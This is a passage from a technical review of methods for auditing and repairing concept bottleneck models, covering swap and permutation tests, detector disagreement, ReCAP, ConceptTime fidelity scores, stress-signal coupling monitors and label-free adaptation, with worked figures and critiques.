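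This is the best evidence for the swap test, which used only task labels to expose bad concepts that task accuracy did not reveal. However, a single swap can mislead. At the two lower weights, swapped accuracy had a standard deviation of about 24 points because a few pairs of models happened to use similar codes. An auditor should therefore train several copies of the model and try every pairing.

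### Which concepts fire, and how many

A head could also use the number of active concepts. If one species typically has 40 of the 112 attributes and another has 25, the head could separate them by counting, and its weights on "black wings" or "hooked beak" would mean little.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used two permutation tests to rule this out. Both feed a trained head the true concept labels and then scramble them:

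- The first test moves the values to the wrong concepts, so that the value for "black wings" might arrive as "hooked beak". Each bird keeps its number of active concepts, so a head that only counted would do as well as before.
- The second test shuffles each concept's values among the birds. Black wings stay as common as they were, but they no longer occur together with the right beaks and bellies.

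In both tests, accuracy fell from 98–100% to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. None of the 1,000 permutations came close to the original accuracy. The heads depend on which concepts are present.

The tests require concept labels and substitute them for the detector's real activations, which may carry extra information. Saralajew and colleagues found that in a standard model the number of concepts with activations near their maximum correlates at 0.575 with the overall strength of the network's internal features. Removing the differences in strength made task accuracy collapse. The number of active concepts may therefore help identify the species in practice, even though it doesn't when the head receives clean labels. Scrambling the real activations would be a better test.

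### Disagreement about one input

The third measure works on a single input and needs no labels. Several detectors each give a probability p that a concept is present. The entropy of one output, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average output, and it splits into two parts:

H(average output) = average of H(each output) + disagreement

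The first part is high when each detector's prediction is uncertain, for instance because a branch hides the bird's legs. The second is high when the detectors make confident but conflicting predictions.

| Outputs of two detectors | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, concept absent | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

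In the last row both detectors are confidently wrong, and the measure is as low as it would be if they were right.

The paper's example is a photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird. The five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that the bird has grey legs. The average is 0.52, so the total uncertainty is almost 1 bit. Ambiguity accounts for 0.32 bits and disagreement for 0.68 (the paper reports the disagreement as 0.47 because it uses natural logarithms). The model classified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

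To see how much the legs mattered, the researchers replaced all five outputs with their average and recalculated the uncertainty about the species. The uncertainty fell by 0.18, one of the largest effects of any single concept in that run. This could help a reviewer find the one concept worth checking.

For a model like the fatigue detector, this measure has the same problem as the swap test. If "gaze stability" rises with fatigue in one copy and falls in another, the two copies will disagree about everyone. An auditor would first have to match concepts across copies, for example by correlating their activations on the training data.

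### Training one detector with several heads

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent private codes. They trained one detector with five heads at once and randomly set a fifth of the activations to zero for each head. Without the random zeroing, the heads would converge on the same solution, since each is a simple linear layer learning from the same inputs. The idea is that training reinforces a misleading activation only if it helps several different heads.

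They then continued training with a penalty on relying on unreliable concepts. Each concept has an unreliability weight for each input:

weight = (1 − balanced accuracy) + disagreement

A concept with a balanced accuracy of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.03 gets a weight of 0.13, while one with a balanced accuracy of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.8. The penalty multiplies this weight by how strongly the prediction error responds to the concept's activation.

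| Training method, concept-label weight 0.1 | Task accuracy, swapped (%) | Concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| Five heads | 48.6 | 62.3 |
| Five heads and penalty | 50.5 | 62.3 |

Swapped accuracy nearly doubled, but almost all of the gain came from using several heads. Concept accuracy remained barely above the 60% that a detector would get by always outputting "absent". One likely reason is that all five heads read the same detector's output, so they can all learn the same private code. On CUB, the full method lowered species accuracy from 70.7% to 69.2%.

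The penalty also needs concept labels to calculate balanced accuracy. A developer who has these labels could instead give them more weight in training, which brought swapped accuracy to 100% in the shapes experiment. The researchers advise against always doing this because the labels may be noisy, especially if an AI model produced them, and because a word such as "large" may mean different things in different tasks. Those are good reasons on real data, but they don't apply to computer-drawn shapes with perfect labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the method helps where it would be needed.

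### Task errors and concept errors

Disagreement can replace a fidelity audit only if it is higher when a concept is wrong. The June paper doesn't test this, although CUB has the labels needed to do so. It reports that disagreement about the concepts correlates strongly with uncertainty about the species (a rank correlation of 0.93), and that uncertainty about the species correlates with species errors (0.46). Species errors are an unreliable sign of concept errors, because they can occur when all the concepts are right, and a wrong concept may not change the predicted species. The paper also has no fatigue data, so whether disagreement would identify people like P005 is unknown.

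Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment on text in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. They attached five concept detectors to one language model and measured how much the outputs varied. For restaurant reviews, with concepts such as food and service, the variation correlated at 0.287 with errors, but these were again errors in the final prediction. For a dataset of 28 emotions, the correlation was only 0.071. Making the detectors more alike also weakened the correlation. When all five used the same dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training), it fell from 0.287 to 0.198 for restaurant reviews.

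More direct evidence comes from medical imaging. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar et al., 2025) estimated the uncertainty of each concept prediction with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one detector many times with different units switched off and measures the spread of its outputs. Wrong predictions generally had higher uncertainty than correct ones.

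So disagreement between Monte Carlo dropout variants of one network predicts concept errors. The Essex measure instead compares networks trained separately. Separate networks can differ more, so their disagreement might predict errors at least as well, but none of these studies tests that.

### Errors that all the detectors share

The CUB result is less reassuring than it looks because the June paper must have used class-level labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. Its heads scored at least 98.2% when given the "true" concepts. Per-image labels can't support a score that high, since Saralajew and colleagues got no more than 37.5% from them.

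If all five detectors had learned to recognise the species and look up its attributes, they would still pass every test in the paper. Their activations would match the labels and each other, any head would work with any detector, and scrambling the concepts would still destroy accuracy because each species has its own pattern of attributes. Given a black tern with white underparts, all five would predict black underparts. The real detectors' concept accuracy of 95.7% is consistent with this explanation.

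A look-up could also explain why disagreement is correlated with species errors. If two detectors take an ani for different species, they will report different leg colours, and the bird is then likely to be misidentified. Disagreement about grey legs would then mostly reflect uncertainty about the species, not the legs.

Swapping without loss shows that the copies learned the same thing, which is not necessarily the thing in the concept's name. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives a formula that makes the blind spot precise. His subject is choosing between classifiers without labels, but the result holds for any yes-or-no prediction. If a detector is wrong on a share e of inputs, the majority of detectors is wrong on a share m, and both are wrong together on a share s, then

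disagreement with the majority = e + m − 2s

If a detector is wrong on 10% of inputs and the majority is wrong on 8%, they disagree on 18% of inputs when they never err together, but on only 4% when they share errors on 7% of inputs. A detector therefore appears more reliable when it shares more of the majority's errors.

One-sided label errors produce such shared mistakes even without a shortcut. Suppose annotators overlook 40% of red bellies but never report one that isn't there. By Nikolaou's formula, a detector that has learned these labels perfectly outputs "present" only when the true probability of a red belly is above 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If the probability for a photograph is 70%, every such detector will output "absent". Testing the detectors on new photographs labelled the same way wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because annotators would label most photographs like this one "absent"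 too.

Shared errors are common. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which analyzed multiple-choice questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling. A concept that is either present or absent has only one wrong answer, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. More accurate detectors may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied AI models used as judges, found that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make the judges' errors more independent.

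An auditor with some concept labels can directly measure how often detectors share an error, which their disagreement doesn't reveal. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts how often each pair of models agrees on a wrong answer. If three of five detectors are wrong about a bird's belly, three of the ten pairs agree on the wrong answer, so the shared-error rate for that bird is 0.3.

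Without labels, the best option is to make the detectors less alike. For CUB, one could train some on per-image labels or restrict some to small patches of the photo. A detector that receives only part of the bird can't share the look-up as easily, though its extra mistakes will also cause some disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on models that stand in for engineering simulations, also treats diversity as central, since near-identical models produce low uncertainty estimates even when they are all wrong.

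### ReCAP: withholding uncertain concepts

A system can also act on uncertainty by leaving out its least certain concepts. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a skin image that four methods all correctly diagnosed as melanoma. One method based its diagnosis on five concepts, two of which were wrong, while ReCAP used three correct ones.

For each concept, the detector gives a probability μ, and Monte Carlo dropout gives an uncertainty σ. The rule is:

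- if σ is above a fixed threshold for that concept, report nothing;
- otherwise report "present" if μ is at least 0.5, and "absent" if it is lower.

This needs no labels for the new image. The researchers tested it on five kinds of medical image. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two follow from them.

| Images | Wrong before (%) | Wrong among concepts kept (%) | Kept (%) | Wrong among concepts withheld (%) | Share of all errors withheld (%) |
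|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 18.3 | 11.0 | 70.4 | 36 | 58 |
| Breast ultrasound | 23.3 | 9.6 | 59.6 | 43 | 75 |
| Skin | 20.6 | 13.7 | 84.4 | 58 | 44 |
| Knee x-rays | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.8 | 24 | 72 |
| White blood cells | 8.2 | 2.7 | 75.9 | 25 | 75 |

The withheld concepts were wrong far more often than the others on all five datasets, which is the clearest evidence here that a label-free signal can find bad concepts on individual inputs. The filter is still rough, since about three in four withheld concepts were right for knees and blood cells. It also missed between a quarter and just over half of all errors because the detector was confident about them, and confident errors are what one would expect from a shortcut.

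ReCAP then reveals the concepts one at a time until the diagnosis is clear enough. To choose the next concept, it calculates a score for each candidate:

score = sum over possible answers of (probability of the answer)³ × G

G is the uncertainty about the diagnosis that would remain after that answer, defined as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses. ReCAP chooses the answer with the lowest score, and withholding is one of the possible answers. Finally, ReCAP removes any concept that made almost no difference to the diagnosis.

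This score works well when two findings matter only in combination, but it can lead ReCAP to pick useless concepts. With two equally likely diagnoses, a finding that occurs in half of all patients and is unrelated to the diagnosis scores 2 × 0.5³ × 0.5, or 0.125. A finding that occurs in 35% of patients with one diagnosis and never with the other scores about 0.27. ReCAP picks the concept with the lowest score first, so it would choose the useless finding. In a simulation where two such common findings were noise, ReCAP's accuracy after two concepts was 23.5 points lower than that of a standard method.

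On the real images it did well. These are averages over the five datasets:

| Method | Uses uncertainty | Explanations with no wrong concept (%) | Diagnostic accuracy (%) | Concepts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCAP | yes | 84.7 | 85.8 | 2.0 |
| Generative IP | no | 65.4 | 83.8 | 4.7 |
| EUAV-IP | yes | 64.0 | 84.2 | 5.5 |
| IUAV-IP | yes | 57.8 | 84.6 | 6.0 |

Among correct diagnoses, the share that relied on at least one wrong concept fell from 27.1% with Generative IP to 9.6% with ReCAP.

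Most of this improvement seems to come from showing fewer concepts. If errors were independent, an explanation with n concepts, each right with probability q, would be free of errors with probability qⁿ. Solving for q on each dataset puts ReCAP's accuracy per concept at most 2.5 points above Generative IP's, and no higher for blood cells. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues report that for blood cells ReCAP's explanations stay over 90% error-free at any length from two to ten concepts, while those of the other methods get worse as they get longer. But the results for each length include only the images for which a method used that many concepts, so the methods may have been tested on different images. Shorter explanations still help a doctor who has to check them.

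The paper's main guarantee covers the choice of concepts but not whether they are correct. If a concept always gets the same answer for the same image, choosing the best-scoring concept at each step separates the diagnoses at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as well as the best possible strategy with the same number of concepts. This bound holds for exact probabilities and is weaker for the learned estimates that ReCAP uses in practice.

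A second result does limit wrong concepts:

expected number of wrong concepts ≤ ε × expected number of concepts reported

Here ε must be an upper limit on the error rate of reported concepts after every possible sequence of earlier answers. This assumes most of what one would want to prove. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues warn that a low average error rate doesn't establish such a limit, and their knee results support this. Reported concepts were wrong 2.4% of the time on average, and explanations contained 2.9 concepts, so at that rate at most 7% of explanations would include an error, but 9.6% did. The concepts in the explanations must have been wrong more often than concepts that passed the uncertainty threshold in general.

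## Time series: scoring an input by its distance from known concepts

Checking where detectors disagree misses the errors they share. Another label-free approach compares each new input with the patterns in the training data. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, November 2026) applies this approach to signals such as brain waves and movement-sensor readings. Its model, ConceptTime, finds its own concepts and gives every input a "fidelity score". Despite its name, the score measures how familiar the input looks, not how well the concepts match reference labels.

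### How ConceptTime finds its concepts

1. A neural network, the forecaster, learns to predict each reading from the ones before it. It returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so it also estimates its own uncertainty. After this training its weights stay fixed.
2. The method computes the forecaster's surprise at each actual reading x. For a single sensor channel, this is ½(log σ² + (x − μ)²/σ²). An error of 2 gives a surprise of 1.2 if σ is 2, but 7.3 if σ is 0.5, so surprise is highest when the forecaster was confident and wrong.
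3. The method cuts the signal into a fixed number of segments, each 8 to 40 readings long, and places the boundaries where surprise is high.
4. It reduces each segment to a short list of numbers, 15 for a single channel. They describe what the forecaster expected, what its errors looked like and when surprise peaked.
5. A standard clustering method sorts the training segments into 8, 16 or 32 clusters. Each cluster is a concept.
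6. Each segment of a new input gets a weight for every cluster, with higher weights for nearer clusters. A small head predicts the task label from these weights.

Clustering by surprise can separate segments that look the same. A flat stretch of signal is expected after a quiet interval but surprising after a spike, so two flat stretches can end up in different clusters. On movement-sensor data, ConceptTime reached 87.7% accuracy when it described segments only by their length and the forecaster's expected values and uncertainty, compared with 42.7% when it used their raw shape.

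Only the head trains on task labels, but the labels still had some influence on the concepts, because Abeywickrama and colleagues chose the number of segments and the contents of each segment's description by accuracy on labelled validation data. Their conclusion that the concepts are immune to leakage from a detector that learns to pass on label information is therefore slightly too strong.

### The score and classifier confidence

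The fidelity score of an input x is

F(x) = exp(−d/τ)

Here d is the average distance from the input's segments to their nearest cluster centres, and τ is the median distance in the training data. The score is 0.37 when d equals τ and 0.05 when d is three times τ. An ordinary input may therefore score only about 0.37, which doesn't mean that the prediction has a 37% chance of being right.

According to the paper, a high score means every segment is close to some cluster, but the score uses an average, which can hide one strange segment among many normal ones. Ten segments at distance τ score 0.37, and so do nine segments at 0.5τ and one at 5.5τ.

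The classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, can stay high when the fidelity score is low. The head receives only the cluster weights, which depend on how much closer a segment is to one cluster than to another. Suppose there are two clusters, and every segment is τ from the first and 3τ from the second. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the fidelity score is 0.37. If every segment moves 5τ further from both clusters, the weights stay the same, so the head makes the same prediction with the same confidence, but the fidelity score falls to 0.002.

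Ordinary classifiers have a similar problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that may confidently misclassify an aeroplane because it shares a feature that separates the two animals.

Distances can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. ConceptTime's forecaster doesn't learn from class labels, so it may keep more of the relevant detail. Still, an input that is unusual only in ways the 15 numbers don't describe will look familiar.

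### Noisy sensors and different machines

The first test used data from smartphones that people wore at the waist while walking, sitting, standing, lying down or using stairs. Abeywickrama and colleagues added random noise to some inputs and shuffled others in time, then checked whether the fidelity score separated the altered inputs from the originals. The score's AUROC rose from 0.864 at the lowest noise level to 0.992 at the highest. Classifier confidence and the distance scores of two other time-series models stayed near chance.

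The original inputs came from people whose data the model hadn't trained on. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the dataset, 70% of the 30 volunteers supplied the training data and the other 30% the test data. The score could therefore detect noise despite the normal differences between people. But noise is a favourable test for ConceptTime, because the method describes segments partly by the forecaster's errors, and random noise is unpredictable.

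A more realistic test, in the paper's appendix, used sensor data from machine bearings under four operating conditions. The researchers trained a model on one condition and checked whether the score could tell new inputs in that condition apart from inputs in another. Across the 12 pairings, the score's average AUROC was 0.666, compared with 0.528 for classifier confidence and 0.533 for the forecaster's average surprise. Comparing segments with clusters therefore improved on using surprise alone.

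An AUROC of 0.666 is too low for a reliable alarm. At a threshold that caught 95% of inputs from the new condition, the score also flagged an average of 72% of inputs from the familiar one. Results varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of 0.187. A detected change wasn't always harmful, since the accuracy of a model applied unchanged to another condition ranged from 30% to 99%.

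### Deleting segments

Abeywickrama and colleagues also used the distances to rank the segments within each input. They deleted the segments one at a time, starting with those closest to a cluster, and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. A low average accuracy during deletion means the ranking began with the segments the classifier relied on.

On brain-wave recordings with and without epileptic seizures, the distance ranking gave the lowest average, 0.804. On the movement data, GradientSHAP, which ranks segments by how strongly they affect the classifier's output, did slightly better than the distance ranking (0.411 against 0.418). Both methods beat a random order on both datasets.

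These deletions replaced a segment's cluster weights with all zeros, which never occurs in real inputs because the weights always add up to 1. The researchers therefore repeated the brain-wave test, replacing the deleted segment's weights with equal weights for all clusters. The distance ranking again came first at 0.751, followed by GradientSHAP at 0.763 and a random order at 0.788.

The deletion test can show that the classifier relies on a segment, but not that the segment's concept is correct.

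### Familiar inputs and correct predictions

ConceptTime's concepts have no reference labels. In the brain-wave data, one cluster is most common in seizure recordings and another is most common in the rest, but nobody checked whether either corresponds to something a neurologist would recognise. To measure concept fidelity, neurologists would have to mark features such as spikes, and an auditor would then test how closely a cluster's weight follows their marks.

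Without such a check, a high score can mislead. If a loose electrode produced the same artefact in many training recordings, the artefact could form its own cluster, and new recordings with the same fault would score well. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that a cluster may reflect a sensor artefact, that the model can misclassify a familiar pattern, and that treating a high score as evidence of correctness could create "false reassurance".

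They also tested whether the score could pick out the classifier's mistakes on ordinary brain-wave recordings. They ranked the recordings by score and calculated the error rate among those above a cut-off. They averaged this rate over all possible cut-offs and subtracted the result for a perfect ranking, so lower is better. Ranking by the fidelity score gave 0.0103, and ranking by classifier confidence gave 0.0012.

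Based on the published figures, the classifier was wrong about 2.3% of the time, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.023. The fidelity score closed a little over half of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one, while classifier confidence closed about 95%. Distance was therefore much better than confidence at detecting noise but much worse at finding mistakes on ordinary inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where distance-based scores mainly target unusual inputs and complicated alternatives rarely beat simple confidence at finding errors.

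Abeywickrama and colleagues don't report results for individual people, so it is unknown whether the score would identify someone like P005 in the fatigue study. The movement data could provide a first test because they include nine test volunteers with an average of about 330 windows each, over ten times as many as each person in the fatigue study. Researchers could compare each volunteer's average score with the classifier's accuracy for that person.

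### When the same signals mean the opposite

A score that depends only on inputs cannot detect every failure, however well it works on noise. Suppose a fatigue detector uses only gaze acceleration, which is 0.3 in most people when alert and 0.7 when fatigued. The training data form two clusters, centred on these values. In one new user, these values are reversed. Both people in the table have equal numbers of alert and fatigued windows.

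| | Typical person | Reversed person |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze acceleration when alert | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gaze acceleration when fatigued | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average distance to nearest cluster | 0 | 0 |
| Fidelity score | 1 | 1 |
| Detector accuracy | 100% | 0% |

Half of each person's windows have a value of 0.3 and half have a value of 0.7, so every score computed from individual windows, including classifier confidence and disagreement between detectors, has the same average for both people. Only the order of the windows differs, and the order distinguishes the two people only if someone knows when each was alert. Even the label-based score from the fatigue study would be 1 for both people, and only its signed version would differ, at 1 and −1.

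Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated the problem on 1.37 million loans. When he changed which loans defaulted but left the applicants' data alone, the readings from all four of his label-free monitors stayed exactly the same, because the monitors use only the applicants' data and the model's outputs, which had not changed. Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models might reveal such changes, but it can't if the models and inputs stay the same.

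Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), on models that rank shares, proves that no combination of input-based scores beats chance if only the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for models that return a set of possible answers. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from a new setting, it is generally impossible to tell how large these sets need to be. Further assumptions can make it possible, for example that the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed, but that assumption fails for the reversed person.

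Han and colleagues also calculate how many labels would solve the problem. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% sure that a fatigue detector's answer sets include the true state at least 90% of the time for each state. By their formula, this takes at least 42 independent labelled windows per state. With fewer, the method has to include that state in every answer set. The fatigue study had only about 16 overlapping windows per state for each person.

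Many failures come with unusual signals, as when a loose sensor changes the readings. But people can also respond to the same task in opposite ways. Borovkova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Patterns of Heart Rate Variability During Prolonged Cognitive Load*, recorded students during up to four hours of mental work. At the start of a subtraction task, heart rate was at or above its resting level in 23 students and below it in 22. In a memory task, the numbers were 13 and 25. Of the 35 students who did both tasks, 17 switched direction between them.

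These were responses to starting work, not to becoming tired. Heart rate didn't change significantly between the students' best phase and their fatigue phase, so the study doesn't prove that fatigue itself has opposite effects in different people, though the reversed rule responses that Jamalifard and colleagues found suggest that it might.

Comparing each person's windows with a known alert period can reveal a reversal. If the detector subtracts each person's alert average, the typical person's fatigued windows become +0.4 and the reversed person's become −0.4. A distance score would flag values near −0.4 if nobody in the training data had them. The Essex detector already rescales its features in a similar way. But the check requires knowing which windows are alert, so it is no longer label-free. It also fails if both directions are common in training, as they were for heart rate.

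### Comparing signals with a known calm period

A wearable stress monitor from August 2026 uses a known calm period in another way. In *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026) trained a stress classifier on wristband recordings from WESAD, a dataset of 15 people. The classifier was right 93% of the time on average, but it missed all 21 of Subject 14's stress windows. Near the start of Subject 14's stress period, the pulse and skin-conductance signals stopped moving together.

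The researchers built a monitor to catch such changes before the classifier makes a prediction:

1. It divides the recordings into one-minute windows and takes three pairs of signals: heart rate and skin conductance, heart rate and skin temperature, and skin conductance and skin temperature.
2. For each pair it calculates the absolute correlation, and the highest absolute correlation with a delay of one to ten seconds. This gives six numbers per window.
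3. It averages these numbers over the person's known calm windows to get a baseline, and measures how far each calm window is from it.
4. It measures the same distance for a new window and calculates p = (1 + number of calm windows at least as far away)/(K + 1), where K is the number of calm windows.
5. If p is at least 0.05, the classifier makes a prediction. Otherwise the monitor withholds the window.

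With 74 calm windows, a new window further from the baseline than all of them gets a p-value of 1/75, or 0.013, and the monitor withholds that window. If three calm windows are at least as far away, the p-value is 4/75, or 0.053, and the classifier makes a prediction.

People whose signals departed more from their baseline tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.607. Subject 14 accounted for almost all of this correlation. Without that person it was +0.185, and the rank correlation for all 15 people was close to zero. In Stress-Predict, a second dataset with 35 people, the correlation was −0.412, but the rank correlation of −0.300 was not statistically significant. The classifier detected only 13% of stress windows in that dataset, so there was little good performance to protect.

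Farahani and colleagues compared their monitor with two simpler ways of withholding the same share of windows:

| False stress alarms | WESAD | Stress-Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 29 | 94 |
| Coupling monitor | 27 | 92 |
| Random windows withheld | 29 | 87 |
| Least confident predictions withheld | 25 | 71 |

Classifier confidence did best on both datasets, and on Stress-Predict even random withholding removed more false alarms than the monitor. For Subject 14, the monitor withheld only three of the 21 stress windows, and the classifier got the other 18 wrong. Farahani and colleagues can't rule out that a sensor artefact caused this subject's unusual signals. They present the monitor as an interpretable warning signal, not a safety guarantee.

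Stress may change how the signals move together, so a large departure from a calm baseline could mean either that the classifier is unreliable or that the person is stressed. A monitor that responded strongly to such changes might withhold the stressed windows that the classifier is supposed to detect.

The monitor also needs labels. Someone has to identify each new user's calm windows, at least 40 of them for the strictest warning level, which takes 20.5 minutes of continuous recording. On Stress-Predict, the researchers also used other people's labelled stress windows to learn how the relationships between signals usually change under stress. They chose a different version of the monitor for each dataset after comparing results, and neither version worked on the other dataset. Anyone with a third dataset would need labels to choose between them.

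The Stress-Predict version comes closest to a check for reversed responses. It scores a window by 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the window's change from baseline and the usual change under stress. The score is 0 if the two changes have the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. But both versions use absolute correlations, which drop the sign. If heart rate and skin conductance rise together in most people, but one falls as the other rises in a new user, the monitor's correlation measures can be the same for both.

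## New people, hospitals and machines: repairing concepts after a flag

When an audit flags a single input, the system can withhold the doubtful concept, but a flag on a whole person, hospital or machine calls for a change to the model. Developers can retrain the head, adjust the concepts or have someone correct them by hand. Most studies of such repairs measure task accuracy, which can recover while the concepts stay wrong. In the shapes study, for example, a retrained head classified every object correctly using badly wrong concepts.

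### How many labels a check takes

An auditor first has to establish that the flag is real. Suppose a concept's correlation with the label is 0.45 in people for whom it works and 0.15 in people for whom it doesn't. On the arctanh scale, these are 0.485 and 0.151, a gap of 0.334. The 95% interval around an observed 0.45 extends 1.96/√(n − 3) in each direction on that scale, so excluding 0.15 takes about 38 independent labelled windows.

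With 38 windows, the check would still miss the difference about half the time, because a person whose true correlation is 0.45 has a measured correlation below 0.45 about as often as above it. Raising the chance of detecting the difference to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which increases the requirement to 74 windows.

| Difference to detect | Independent windows for 80% power |
|---|---|
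| 0.45 from 0.15 | 74 |
| 0.45 from −0.45 (a reversed concept) | 12 |
| A rise from 0.15 to 0.45 between two recordings | 144 in each |

The fatigue study's windows are equivalent to about 17 independent ones per person, which is enough only for the reversal. Recording 74 ten-second windows without overlap takes a little over 12 minutes, or longer if the signals drift. Half of them have to come from a time when the person is tired, which is harder to arrange.

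The last row of the table shows how many windows it takes to check a repair on fresh data, where both scores are noisy. Running the old and new models on the same windows usually takes fewer windows, as long as the repair didn't use them.

### Moving a model between machines

A few labels can help ConceptTime, the time-series model that uses clusters of signal segments as concepts, adapt to a new operating condition. Abeywickrama and colleagues trained the model on bearings under one condition and applied it to another, for all 12 pairings of four conditions. In every row below except the first, they trained a new head on 5% of the labels from the new condition.

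| Forecaster | Clusters | New head | Mean task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | No | 67.6 |
| Old | Old | Yes | 91.1 |
| Retrained on unlabelled data | Old | Yes | 94.4 |
| Old | Relearned on unlabelled data | Yes | 91.7 |
| Retrained on unlabelled data | Relearned on unlabelled data | Yes | 90.5 |

An ordinary network, fine-tuned in full on the same 5% of labels, averaged 90.8%.

The model in the last row uses nothing from the old condition. It reaches 90.5%, so the old forecaster and clusters together add only about half a point. Most of the jump from 67.6% to 91.1% therefore comes from the new labels. The old clusters seem more valuable with a retrained forecaster, where they add about four points.

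That advantage is uncertain, because results for single pairings varied a lot between runs. The paper reports results twice for the setting with the old forecaster, old clusters and a new head, and for one pairing the two accuracies are 75.8% and 87.7%.

Not every model needed repair. A new head made no real difference for the pairing that worked best unchanged, and it lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 92.0% for another. The clusters have no reference labels, so none of these figures measures whether a cluster still represents the same pattern after the move.

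### Adapting concepts without labels

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to do without new labels altogether. They described their method, CONDA, as the first of its kind for concept bottlenecks built on large pre-trained models. It works through the new images in batches:

1. Two classifiers that use the pre-trained model directly, without concepts, guess the class of each image. The more confident guess becomes the image's pseudo-label.
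2. CONDA shifts the concept directions until the activations for each guessed class resemble those the class had in training.
3. It retrains the head on the pseudo-labels.
4. It adds a few new concepts, with a head of their own, to capture what the old ones miss.

The results depended heavily on the data. All but one of the rows below use post-hoc concept bottleneck models:

| New images | Task accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
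|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds on unfamiliar backgrounds | 32.0 | 60.7 |
| Cats and dogs in unfamiliar surroundings | 84.5 | 93.7 |
| Cats and dogs with heavy noise added | 89.0 | 67.6 |
| Lymph node tissue from a different source | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| The same tissue, with concepts learned to maximise accuracy | 95.0 | 92.5 |

The gain of 28.7 points on the birds is the largest in the paper, but guessing between two classes would give 50%. Wrong pseudo-labels seem to be the main obstacle. When the researchers used the true labels instead, accuracy on the birds reached 95.4%, though this is an upper limit because the method had just adapted to the same images. In the two rows where accuracy fell, the original concept model was better than the classifiers that supplied the pseudo-labels.

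The second step can also damage a correct concept. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water in the training photographs, but many of the new photographs show them on land. Making the new activations resemble the old ones would raise the "water" activation in photographs without water. The step had little effect on these photographs when the researchers kept the concept directions close to their original values. When they used the step alone and let the directions move freely, accuracy for the class with the lower accuracy fell almost to zero.

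After the full adaptation, land concepts counted as evidence for "waterbird". Choi and colleagues see this as a success because the explanation now reflects the new photographs. But these concepts still describe the background rather than the bird, and another change of scenery could make the model fail again.

Pseudo-labels remain a weak point of the wider field. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists unreliable self-supervision as a drawback of adapting a trained model without labels. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three such methods with an unchanged image classifier. The unchanged model is the right baseline for any repair that might make the model worse.

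### Aligning brain recordings across people

Developers can make a new person's signals look more like everyone else's instead of changing the concepts. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, examined what this achieves for scalp recordings of people imagining movements. They summarised each trial as a covariance matrix, which records how the signals at eight electrodes vary together. They then transformed each person's matrices so that everyone had the same average, which doesn't require knowing which movement the person imagined.

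In a dataset of nine people and four movements, alignment raised a simple classifier's accuracy on new people from 31.8% to 45.3%, with chance at 25%. In the group's own data, from 19 people and five movements, two classifiers improved by only two and three percentage points. Alignment also removed almost all information about the person's identity. A classifier identified the person from a single trial 95.9% of the time before alignment and 5.4% after, with chance at 5.3%.

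The researchers also measured which imagined movements produce similar signals in each person. For example, left-hand and right-hand signals might be close together and far from the signals for feet in one person but not in another. The average correlation between two people's patterns was 0.181, both before and after alignment. The estimated maximum agreement, given the noise, was 0.423.

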